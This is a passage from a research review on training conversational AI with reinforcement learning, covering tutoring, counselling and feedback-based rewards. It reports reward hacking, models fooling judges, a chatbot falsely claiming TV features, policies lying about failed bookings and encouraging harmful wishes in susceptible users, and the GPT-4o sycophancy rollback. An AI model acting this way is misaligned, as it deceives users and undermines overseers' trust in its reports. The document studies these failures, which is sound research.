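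In simulated tutoring on school mathematics problems, the workshop version improved student outcomes by 50% over tutors that were only prompted. Choosing among four moves probably leaves less room for shortcuts than writing freely, though a reply meant to instruct can still contain the solution. The earlier version also gives a higher reward for solving the problem sooner. With a discount of 0.95 per turn, for instance, success at turn 3 earns a reward of 0.86 and success at turn 10 earns 0.60. Giving away the answer is a quick way to succeed, so planning over the whole conversation does not by itself remove the incentive to do it.

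### One score for many turns

Scoring the whole conversation makes it harder to tell which replies deserved the score, since GRPO gives them all the same advantage.

Suppose a tutor makes a sarcastic remark in half of its conversations, and the remark lowers the student's chance of a correct answer from 70% to 60%. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average is 0.65. Conversations with the remark succeed 60% of the time, with an advantage of +0.35, and fail 40% of the time, with an advantage of −0.65. The average push on the remark is

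0.6 × 0.35 − 0.4 × 0.65 = −0.05.

Training discourages the remark on average, even though most of the conversations that contain it produce updates that make it more likely. The signal is weak compared with the noise, and distinguishing a ten-point difference from chance would take about 180 conversations with the remark and 180 without it. Training on a shared score is therefore slow to remove bad replies that lower the score only slightly, although it doesn't favour bad replies as such.

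*TRACE* (2026) describes a real case from an agent that searches the web rather than a dialogue. The agent had already found the fees it needed to compare, but it then searched the page for the words "fees greater than", found no match, and wrongly answered zero. A method that estimates credit for each step assigned most of the penalty to this search, whereas GRPO with only a final score would penalize the useful earlier steps equally. Comparing the same turn across several conversations does not easily solve this problem, because the conversations may have reached quite different states by then, as *RTPO* (2026) explains.

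*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scores each reply in an emotional support conversation. A judge tracks how far a simulated user is from having three kinds of need for empathy met, and the reward for each reply is the reduction in that distance. Scoring replies by the distance itself would reward a poor reply to a user who already felt better. The method combines this immediate reward with the progress made in later turns.

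On EMPA, a benchmark of long support conversations, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 68.9 before training, 73.6 after GRPO with one score per conversation, and 84.2 after training with a score for each turn. However, Zhang and colleagues built the training environment from EMPA, so the benchmark and the reward measure much the same thing. On EQ-Bench, an emotional intelligence test that was not part of the reward, the scores were 74.0, 74.6 and 75.7. Turn-level scoring still did better there, but by about one point instead of more than ten.

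More frequent scores give the policy more opportunities to exploit the scorer. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey of tutoring systems, describes a choice between dense rewards, which are easier for the policy to learn from but also easier to game, and delayed outcomes, which are closer to student learning but noisy.

### The user can change too

A user can change in response to what a model writes, while a mathematics problem stays the same. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) treats the user as the part of the environment that determines what happens after each reply. A policy can therefore earn reward by changing the user instead of doing the task. For example, if a customer-service assistant receives a reward of 1 whenever the customer confirms that a problem is solved, it can solve the problem,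 or it can get the same reward by convincing the customer that the fault will clear up overnight.

In their tutoring environment, Macina and colleagues reward the tutor by comparing the student's success after tutoring with the student's success before it. If they took the first measurement during the conversation, a tutor could raise its reward by confusing the student beforehand and then clearing up the confusion. They therefore take that measurement before the tutor has written anything.

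This precaution doesn't cover every way a tutor can influence what a student says, as the trick of having the student repeat the answer showed. A policy may also learn ways to influence a simulated user that don't work on people. One assistant that Suh and colleagues trained with a role-played user improved its scores with that user but not with human participants.

### Ratings come before consequences

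The assistant usually knows only part of the user's goal. In Suh and colleagues' training setup, the simulated user and the judge receive a summary of what the user wants, but the assistant has to infer it from the messages. The user also lacks information, because they often can't check what the assistant writes until after they have rated it.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when training rewards those early ratings. In their main experiment, a chatbot advises a shopper on three products. The shopper has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see the table of product features. Buying nothing is worth 0 to the shopper, and buying a product that fails the requirement is worth −1. Buying a suitable product is worth the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1.

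A larger language model played the shopper and compared pairs of conversations. Under the usual method, it compared them before learning how the purchase turned out. During training, the ratings rose while the real value to the shopper fell below zero. In one example, no television had 8K resolution, but the trained chatbot claimed that two did.

In the alternative, *hindsight simulation*, the simulated shopper learns the outcome of the purchase, here whether the television has 8K resolution, before comparing the conversations. Claiming that the television has a feature it lacks no longer helps the chatbot, because the claim doesn't change the outcome. Training this way raised both the ratings and the real value.

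Liang and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people. Participants gave one rating after deciding whether to buy a product and another after those who bought it had learned whether it met their requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
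| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. Among users of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the rating did not correlate significantly with the real value.

Hindsight is unusually easy to simulate in this experiment because the relevant consequence is a single fact in a table, and participants chose from a few fixed questions and received prepared replies. It is much harder to simulate whether a student will remember a method next month or whether a patient will cope better. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulations.

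A tutor's reward can also miss benefits that arrive late. The training by Macina and colleagues more than doubled how often their tutor pressed students to justify their reasoning, which can help within one conversation. But it also trained out *support fading*, which means gradually withdrawing help, for example by assigning independent work. The benefits of fading come after the scored episode, so the reward did not count them.

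### Who ends the conversation?

The tutors trained by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues and by Macina and colleagues can end the conversation before the turn limit, so they have some control over what the scorer assesses. Suppose a counsellor's first reply comforts the patient and scores 0.9, and its second brings up the patient's drinking and scores 0.6. If the reward is the average, stopping after the first reply earns 0.9 and continuing earns 0.75. If the reward is the sum, continuing earns 1.5, and the policy is rewarded for prolonging every conversation. Neither rule depends on whether the patient needs to talk about drinking.

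Length penalties, like the one in *CollabLLM*, add to the incentive to end a conversation early. Suh and colleagues let the user decide when to stop, within a limit of five exchanges, so the policy can't end the conversation directly, but it can still write replies that encourage the user to leave. This danger is inferred from the incentives, since researchers don't seem to have tested early closing by itself.

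### Does reading the whole conversation help the scorer?

A longer conversation also gives a scorer more evidence. One reply that starts with "Okay" is harmless, but four in a row look mechanical. If an assistant promises to come back to a customer's second question and never does, only a scorer that reads to the end can penalise it.

Showing the scorer earlier turns has not been enough to prevent reward hacking. The judge used by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues read complete conversations and still missed leaks such as "2+3=?". Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling model over several turns and showed the reward model its earlier replies, but reward hacking occurred much as it had in single-turn training. Earlier replies help only if the scorer penalizes repetition, and a reward model trained to predict which next reply people prefer may never have learned to do that.

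## What shortcuts appear when a learned model of human preference gives the score?

When a reward model scores replies, the shortcuts a policy learns are mostly stylistic, such as stock openings, extra questions and padding. These features were correlated with good replies in the reward model's training data, but the policy can add them to any reply, good or bad.

### From pairs of replies to a score

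A reward model is usually a language model adapted to output a single number, the score *r* of a reply. For two replies to the same message, the Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap between their scores into the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B:

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The gap is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 5 to every score would not change it.

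Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If the person in the example chose A, training widens the gap in proportion to 27%, the probability the model gave to B. If the person chose B, training narrows the gap in proportion to 73%, the probability the model gave to A. Over many similar pairs, these adjustments cancel out when people choose A 73% of the time. The gap therefore depends on how often people prefer one kind of reply to another, not on why they prefer it.

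### How style gets into the score

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs of replies from a public collection on which several widely used reward models were trained. When only one reply contained a list, people had chosen that reply 65.5% of the time. People may like lists, or the better replies may just have contained more of them, but the Bradley-Terry formula treats both cases alike.

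A reward model that detected only lists would fit those choices best by giving every reply with a list a bonus of ln(0.655 / 0.345), or about 0.64. This bonus is calculated from the 65.5% figure, and a real reward model's bonus will differ because it also responds to content. A policy can then get the bonus by putting a list in any reply, including one to someone who has just been bereaved.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested how much reward models depend on such features by having GPT‑4o rewrite replies to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They then compared the choices of four reward models with the majority votes of human raters. On average, the exaggerated features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a clear positive correlation with a reward model's (+0.36). The reward models disagreed with the human majority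 more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time on lists, so people seem largely to share the reward models' preference for lists. The test covered single replies to English questions, not conversations.

Style may also be the easiest thing to learn. *WorldPM* (2025) studied preference models of different sizes. Their accuracy was stable throughout training when people had chosen the longer reply, but improved only slowly with more data when people had chosen the shorter one. More data and larger models reduced the dependence on style, but the models' choices still followed style more closely than people's did.

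### Overoptimisation

Training a policy is in effect a search for high-scoring replies, and some of the replies it finds are ones the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the search continues. Instead of human ratings, which would have cost too much, they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard and trained smaller reward models on its choices. When they optimised a policy against a small reward model, the small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

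For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with

*R* = *d*(α − β log *d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's word probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The coefficient α sets the early gains and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors eat into them. By this formula, the gold score is back where it started once *d* reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak.

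Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Penalising the policy for drifting from the starting model had roughly the same effect as stopping the training early, and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that model.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 11%. A policy that moves further from its starting point than the comparisons can support risks overoptimisation.

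### Scoring a counsellor's reply

Counselling replies are hard for a reward model to score because some bad ones look caring and do their harm over weeks. In *PRMB*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 reward models and judges on replies from cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured therapy that works on patients' thoughts and habits. Each test compared a counsellor's original reply with replies that language models had written to contain a subtle fault.

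The best reward model chose the original over a faulty reply in 86% of pairs, but ranked it above four faulty replies at once only 67% of the time. Zhou and colleagues treat this drop as a sign that pairwise tests overstate how good reward models are. The drop would be even larger if the four comparisons were independent, since a model that got each one right 86% of the time would get all four right only about 56% of the time. The drop still matters for training because GRPO compares a whole group of replies, so a reward model that is right about most pairs can still reward the one bad reply it overrates.

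The top three reward models and the top three judges also did worse, on average, on harms that develop slowly. They chose correctly in 86% of pairs when the fault was misbehaviour by the therapist, such as judging the patient, but in 79% when it was a negative effect of the treatment, such as a loss of hope. These figures may overstate how well the scorers detect harm, because language models wrote all the faulty replies and a scorer could identify some of them by their style.

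### Training on psychologists' preferences

Sword Health, a healthcare company, trained a counselling model against a reward model of this kind, and Baldo and colleagues reported the results in October 2026. The reward model learned from about 30,000 comparisons based on clinical psychologists' annotations, and it matched about 78% of the choices in its test set. The counselling model had 35 billion parameters and some earlier training in clinical appropriateness. In each of 200 GRPO steps, it wrote a group of 16 possible next replies to each of 32 real conversations.

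Baldo and colleagues used MindEval, a benchmark developed at the same company (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), as a held-out measure. A language model plays a patient with a detailed life history, the model under test plays the counsellor, and a judge grades the whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria, including clinical competence, the relationship with the patient, and whether the replies sound natural. All 12 leading models that Pombal and colleagues tested averaged below 4.

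| Training reward | Reward-model score near the end | MindEval at its peak | MindEval near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Reward model with evolving penalties | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.84 |

When the reward model alone provided the reward, its score rose throughout training, while the MindEval score climbed to 3.69 and then fell to an average of 3.39 over steps 150 to 200. The scores on all five criteria fell, but about half of the total decline came from the criterion for communication problems typical of AI, which covers repeated phrases and formulaic structure. That score dropped from 3.29 to 2.52, while clinical competence fell only from 3.66 to 3.54. The policy mainly became more mechanical as a counsellor, though it also became somewhat less competent.

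### When a harmless habit becomes a fault

The share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60% during training. Baldo and colleagues checked the final policy's replies against a list of 20 bad habits compiled during the run with penalties. Over 90% of the replies showed at least one, and the average reply showed more than four, almost three times as many as at the start of training.

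One habit was the *stacked question*, in which the counsellor asks two or more separate questions in one reply. The patient has to answer several things at once or choose which to ignore. Another was the *two-option question*, such as whether the patient would rather try a breathing exercise or talk about work. The patient has to choose between the counsellor's two options, which may not include what is bothering them.

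In one example, a patient worried about a sick grandfather wrote that praying was all they could do. The policy trained on the reward model alone opened with "Okay, I hear you", repeated the patient's list of worries, and asked whether they wanted to talk about something else or keep going. The policy trained with penalties wrote that it was glad the patient had prayer to turn to, and asked what they were praying for.

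None of these habits is a serious fault in a single reply, since good counsellors sometimes open with "Okay" or offer a choice. But comparing two replies doesn't show how often a counsellor should do these things, and training turns a slight preference for them into a fixed habit.

Suppose the reward model adds 0.1 (an invented number) to the score of any reply that opens with "Okay". If 60% of the replies in a GRPO group open that way, the average bonus in the group is 0.06. Other things being equal, a reply with "Okay" scores 0.04 above the average and one without it scores 0.06 below. Training therefore makes "Okay" more common, and keeps favoring it until every reply in the group opens that way.

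A second experiment, on short stories, had the same result. Without penalties, the policy's score on an outside writing benchmark fell from a peak of 58.9 to 56.0, and by the end of training almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Repetition had also spread to the policy's private reasoning before each story, although the reward model scored only the story.

### Penalties written during training

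The remedy that Baldo and colleagues propose, which they call Dynalize, keeps the reward model and adds penalties for shortcuts as they appear. It works in a cycle:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their reward-model scores. Labels tell it which replies scored above the average of their group, since those are the ones that training reinforces.
2. It looks for bad habits among the high-scoring replies and describes each as a written penalty. A proposed penalty needs evidence from replies to at least two different conversations, and a second check discards it if an existing penalty already covers the habit. Each cycle adds at most one.
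3. A smaller language model, acting as judge, checks every new reply against all the active penalties.
4. When no reply in a training step triggers a penalty any more, the system retires it.

The reward for a reply *y* to a conversation *x* is

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*_RM(*x*, *y*) − λ · Σ *h*_j(*x*, *y*).

Here *r*_RM is the reward model's score, and *h*_j is 1 if the judge finds the habit described by penalty *j* and 0 otherwise. The penalty weight λ was 0.5. A reply that scores 1.4 but shows two of the habits gets a reward of 0.4, less than a reply that scores 0.9 and shows none.

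Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score gap of 0.5 means people choose the higher-scoring reply 62% of the time, so one penalty cancels a feature that would by itself produce that preference. A habit could persist despite its penalty if it earned a larger bonus or came with a much better reply.

The first penalty, added at step 5, was for telling patients what they had realised before they had said so. Penalties followed for stacked questions at step 37, filler openings such as "Okay, so" at step 47, and two-option questions at step 97. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps. The most common ones, including stacked questions and filler openings, became much less frequent but lasted until the end of training.

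With these penalties, the policy's MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and averaged 3.84 near the end of training. This decline was much smaller than that of the policy trained on the reward model alone.

A developer could also avoid most of the decline by stopping training at the peak, if a benchmark like MindEval were available to show where the peak was. Compared with stopping at the peak, the penalties raise the score by 0.15 points (3.84 against 3.69) instead of 0.45. The remaining advantage suggests that the penalties let the policy learn more from the reward model than it otherwise could before shortcuts began to lower its score.

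The method can penalize a pattern only after it has appeared, because the language model that writes the penalties has to find it in the replies. Under Dynalize, the "Okay" habit at first grew as it had without penalties, and stopped growing only once a penalty explicitly covered it. A rare but dangerous reply might never appear in a sample of 32. The method is also poorly suited to harms that appear only in what later happens to the patient, since the judge can penalize only what is visible in the text.

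The list of habits also reflects the judgment of a language model. One penalty was for introducing an observation with a phrase such as "tell me if this misses the mark", but a counsellor may have good reason to offer an interpretation tentatively, so that the patient can reject it. Five of the 20 penalties were for explaining too much about why an exercise works or why a symptom matters, even though the list had been checked for duplicates. When several of those five are active, one paragraph of explanation can lead to several deductions.

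### The same decline with a simulated patient

In the experiments so far, the policy wrote one reply to a conversation that someone else had started. In the multi-turn run, each rollout started from a real conversation, and then the policy and a simulated patient took turns, with the policy writing up to four replies. The reward was the reward model's average score for these replies.

The MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept climbing. With penalties, the MindEval score stayed high. The penalty-writing model found 13 habits in this run, including asking several questions at once and asking questions that offer two options. Other habits relate more to the conversation as a whole, such as closing with a routine question about whether there is anything else to discuss.

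The judge deducted each penalty once per rollout, no matter how many replies showed the habit. A policy that opened all four replies with "Okay" lost no more than one that did so once. This rule gave the policy little reason to avoid repetition, although repetition was the original complaint.

Retraining the reward model on examples of the discovered habits did not prevent the decline either.

### How good is the evidence from counselling?

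MindEval itself uses language models as judges. Pombal and colleagues checked their judge against four psychologists, who rated conversations in which three models counselled the same simulated patients. The judge agreed with the psychologists' average ratings about which of two models had done better with a given patient 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Each psychologist agreed with the average of the others 59% to 68% of the time. The judge was thus about as reliable as a psychologist, but the psychologists often disagreed with each other.

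That check applied to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but to save money Baldo and colleagues used GLM 5.2 as both the judge and the simulated patient. GLM 5.2 also wrote the penalties, which weakens MindEval as a held-out measure for the penalised policy, since a model may give higher marks to replies that avoid the faults it would pick out. They therefore had two other models grade the same conversations. Both sets of scores showed the same decline without penalties, and the penalised policy was 0.46 and 0.64 points ahead near the end, compared with 0.45 under the original judge.

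A second overlap remains even with a different judge. The instructions for writing penalties suggest looking for formulaic openings and templated structure, and one of MindEval's five criteria also marks counsellors down for these patterns. That criterion accounts for about half of the penalised policy's lead. The policy also leads by 0.19 to 0.35 points on each of the other four, so the improvement doesn't come only from removing these patterns.

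The counselling conversations are private, for good reason, and so is the reward model, so outsiders cannot repeat the main experiment. The short-story experiment used a public reward model and public prompts, and Baldo and colleagues have promised to release their code. Each counselling result in the table comes from a single training run. Three judges and a second task make it fairly convincing that the reward model's scores diverged from MindEval's. Language models produced all the scores, so it is unknown how much better a patient would find the penalised counsellor.

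### Shortcuts against a prompted judge

A language model prompted to act as a judge can replace a reward model. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) used one in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* to score a policy that predicts what a person will say next in an everyday conversation. The judge compared each prediction with the person's real words and awarded up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the relevant information. The policy and the judge were both based on the same 3-billion-parameter model.

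The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.8 out of 2 when the policy could reason before answering and about 1.4 when it couldn't. Human raters, who didn't know which lines were real, preferred the untrained model's line to the real one 36.5% of the time. They never preferred a line from either version of the policy trained against the judge.

The policies learned to write very long replies, reaffirm details of the conversation for no reason, and ask unnecessary questions. They also repeated recent lines word for word or put several alternative replies in parentheses. Listing alternatives could help satisfy a judge that checks for missing information, because a reply that covers three possible answers is more likely to include the real one. When Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, other shortcuts appeared.

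All these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge, although its scores had agreed fairly well with the small judge's when the researchers chose the small one. Agreement on ordinary replies was evidently a poor predictor of how reliable the small judge would be during training. But Gandhi and colleagues did not train a policy against the stronger judge, so they didn't test whether training would find different shortcuts there.

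Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, did train against judges of different sizes, on school mathematics, where anyone can check who is right. The judges saw each solution but not the correct answer. These are the results for a policy with half a billion parameters, before training and after 150 steps, with three judges from one model family:

| Judge's size (parameters) | Solutions the judge accepted | Solutions that were correct |
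|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The larger judges were harder to fool, but even the largest accepted a fluent solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Across model families, size didn't guarantee that a judge would be hard to fool, since some judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters were far easier to fool than others. None of the larger judges made the policy better at mathematics. Rewarding correct answers didn't clearly help this small policy either, though it did help a larger one.

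Another possible defence is a judge that reasons before it grades. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate a much larger one, which served as the gold standard. When policies were trained with judges that didn't reason, rewards rose while gold scores fell, as Gao and colleagues had found. Policies trained with reasoning judges earned high gold scores, but when the researchers read the replies, they found that the policies had learned to mislead the gold judge as well. The same tactics also worked on GPT‑4.1, which wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing part of a popular benchmark that uses GPT‑4.1 as its judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

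## What happens when users' own reactions are the reward?

A developer can use users' own reactions, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a return visit, as the reward instead of predicting what people prefer. Models trained on real or simulated reactions win more approval, but some have also learned to encourage harmful plans, lie about failed bookings and end conversations for no reason.

### Approval and benefit

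Users' reactions seem to be the most direct measure available of how well a model serves them, because users know what they wanted and whether they feel they got it. Paid raters judge replies to other people's questions and follow a company's guidelines.

But a user can approve of a reply that does them no good. The reply may flatter them or contain an error they don't notice. They may also be unable to judge it yet, like the shoppers in the experiment by Liang and colleagues. Engagement, meaning how much or how often people use a system, is also ambiguous. A student may return to a tutor every evening because it explains things well or because it does their homework.

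### How much do people prefer agreement?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had blamed the writer in all of them, but 11 leading AI models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in such a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. The table shows the estimated effect of sycophancy in points on a seven-point scale.

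| Measure | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated author varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants gave better ratings to the replies that left them less willing to apologise. The difference was only about half a point to a point, but training can reinforce a type of reply that has a small, consistent advantage, as happened when "Okay" spread among counselling replies.

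In the second experiment, some participants believed a person had written the reply and others believed an AI had. They rated the source higher when they thought it was human, but this belief made no significant difference to how much the reply swayed them. Trusting the source less therefore didn't protect people from its influence.

The live-chat result is the most realistic, but it is harder to call the participants' greater confidence a mistake. Cheng, Lee and colleagues report in their 2025 preprint that they deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, so some participants may have been in the right. All three experiments also compared endorsement with disapproval, so the results might simply reflect a dislike of criticism.

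Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral assistant that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In one of their studies, 500 people chatted briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, unlabelled and in random order. When asked, 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to mention objective advice.

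In the longest study, 1,364 people either used no AI or discussed personal topics with one assistant every other day for three weeks. Throughout, users of the sycophantic assistant found their conversations more helpful than users of the neutral one did, and their sense of being understood grew. They also reported lower satisfaction with their real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people. This effect was small, and the measure was exploratory. Waiting three weeks would not have fixed the problem with using approval as a reward, because a developer relying on the ratings would still have picked the sycophantic assistant.

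The preference may have a limit. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT‑5.4-mini four sets of instructions. They first tested each version on factual questions with a simulated user who kept arguing for a wrong answer. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions.

| Instructions | Correct final answers under pressure | Mean satisfaction (1 to 5) |
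|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | 3.76 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 4.41 |
| Prioritise agreement and validation | 8.7% | Not significantly different from no special instructions |

The fourth version, which was more mildly sycophantic, was correct 44.7% of the time and also had no significant advantage over the ordinary model. The ordinary model may already get most of the approval that agreement can bring. Groups of about 50 people may also have been too small to reveal a slight further gain.

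The instructions changed both the assistant's warmth and its willingness to disagree, so Naveed and Fain can't tell which change lowered its ratings. If it was the change in warmth, a policy might be able to stay candid and regain approval by being kinder. In a second study, 198 people wrote emails with the assistant's feedback, and which version they used did not significantly affect the quality of the final emails.

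### Training on simulated thumbs

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) directly tested what a policy learns from users' reactions, which people's preference for agreement doesn't show by itself. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, in four settings they built so that a harmful reply could earn a better rating than an honest one.

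| Setting | What the simulated user rates highly | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking a ticket | Apparent success, when the booking tool has failed and the user can't see the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | The conversation after taking the action and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
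| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

Real users usually rate a single reply without seeing an alternative. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from replies individually labelled as good or bad. In each round, they had the current policy talk to simulated users, then trained it on the best and worst conversations before the next round.

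The original model had safety training and behaved well in almost all of these settings, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Models from another family, Gemma 2, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same tendency.

Not everyone who talks to a chatbot about drugs would reward it for encouragement, so in the therapy setting Williams and colleagues divided the users into two groups. Most were independent and rated sound advice highly. The rest were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and rated encouragement highly. Each conversation began with a short description of the user that hinted at their character.

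Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It could tell the two groups apart even when their descriptions didn't mention gullibility but differed in other ways.

Suppose, as a simplification, that 2% of users are susceptible and approve only of encouragement, while the other 98% approve only of sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice earns approval from 98% of users, and encouraging everyone earns it from 2%. A policy that can tell the two groups apart and give each the response it approves of earns approval from all of them. This is only two percentage points better than giving everyone sound advice, but the reward still favors it because it includes no penalty for treating susceptible users this way.

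### Why averages and spot checks miss it

A developer who looks at average approval will see an improvement. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing none of the harmful ones. Reviewers who write their own test questions may do worse, because their questions lack the hints that trigger the harmful behaviour.

Public benchmarks can also miss harmful behavior learned from user feedback. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. The scores often barely changed, even for models trained in settings where every user rewarded harm. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained models scored no differently from the original model. Mixing in safety data and filtering the conversations with a judge only partly prevented the harmful behavior.

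The models' reasoning was no more reliable as a warning. When the researchers had a trained policy reason privately before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Training had not included such reasoning, so the policy seems to have learned to justify harmful advice as it learned to give it.

Williams and colleagues did not test with real users, partly for ethical reasons, and they concede that the setting in which risky actions lead to good experiences is unrealistic. The conversations were also only one or two replies long. The experiments show that this kind of reward can teach a policy to target particular people, but they don't measure how often this happens in commercial training.

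*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. A separate Claude model checked them for the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, most often because the assistant validated what the user already believed. In some, the assistant agreed over dozens of exchanges that the user was the target of a conspiracy.

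Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with this kind of potential more often than to the average conversation. Most users who had visibly adopted a false belief and acted on it kept believing it, so asking them again later might not have changed the rating.

About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis. That is rarer than the 2% in the simulation, but Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the targeting faded as the susceptible group shrank. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use. An average over all conversations therefore mostly reflects topics where the problem is rare.

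*Who's in Charge?* observed conversations with finished models and did not vary how they were trained, so it does not prove that training on thumbs-up ratings caused the behaviour. But training a model with the ratings from these conversations as a reward would encourage the behaviour.

### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, with hundreds of millions of users. According to OpenAI, the update's training included, among other changes, an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

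Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new model and compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the release tests measured it. OpenAI decided to release the model based on the evaluation and A/B test results, despite the testers' doubts.

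By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was flattering users and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two replies, and patterns of use. The new reward also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the A/B test was not a held-out measure. A policy that had learned to win approval by flattering people should be expected to do well on it, which makes the positive result less surprising.

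OpenAI assigned blame more firmly in its first account than in its second. In the first, it said without qualification that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, published on 2 May, it confirmed that the update contained the new reward, that the model became noticeably more sycophantic, and that the tests missed it. But it gave only an "early assessment" of the cause, which was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen ChatGPT's memory of past conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

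User feedback is a plausible cause, and the experiments on people's preferences make it more plausible. But neither account gives the weight of this new signal, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a training run that left it out, which would isolate its effect.

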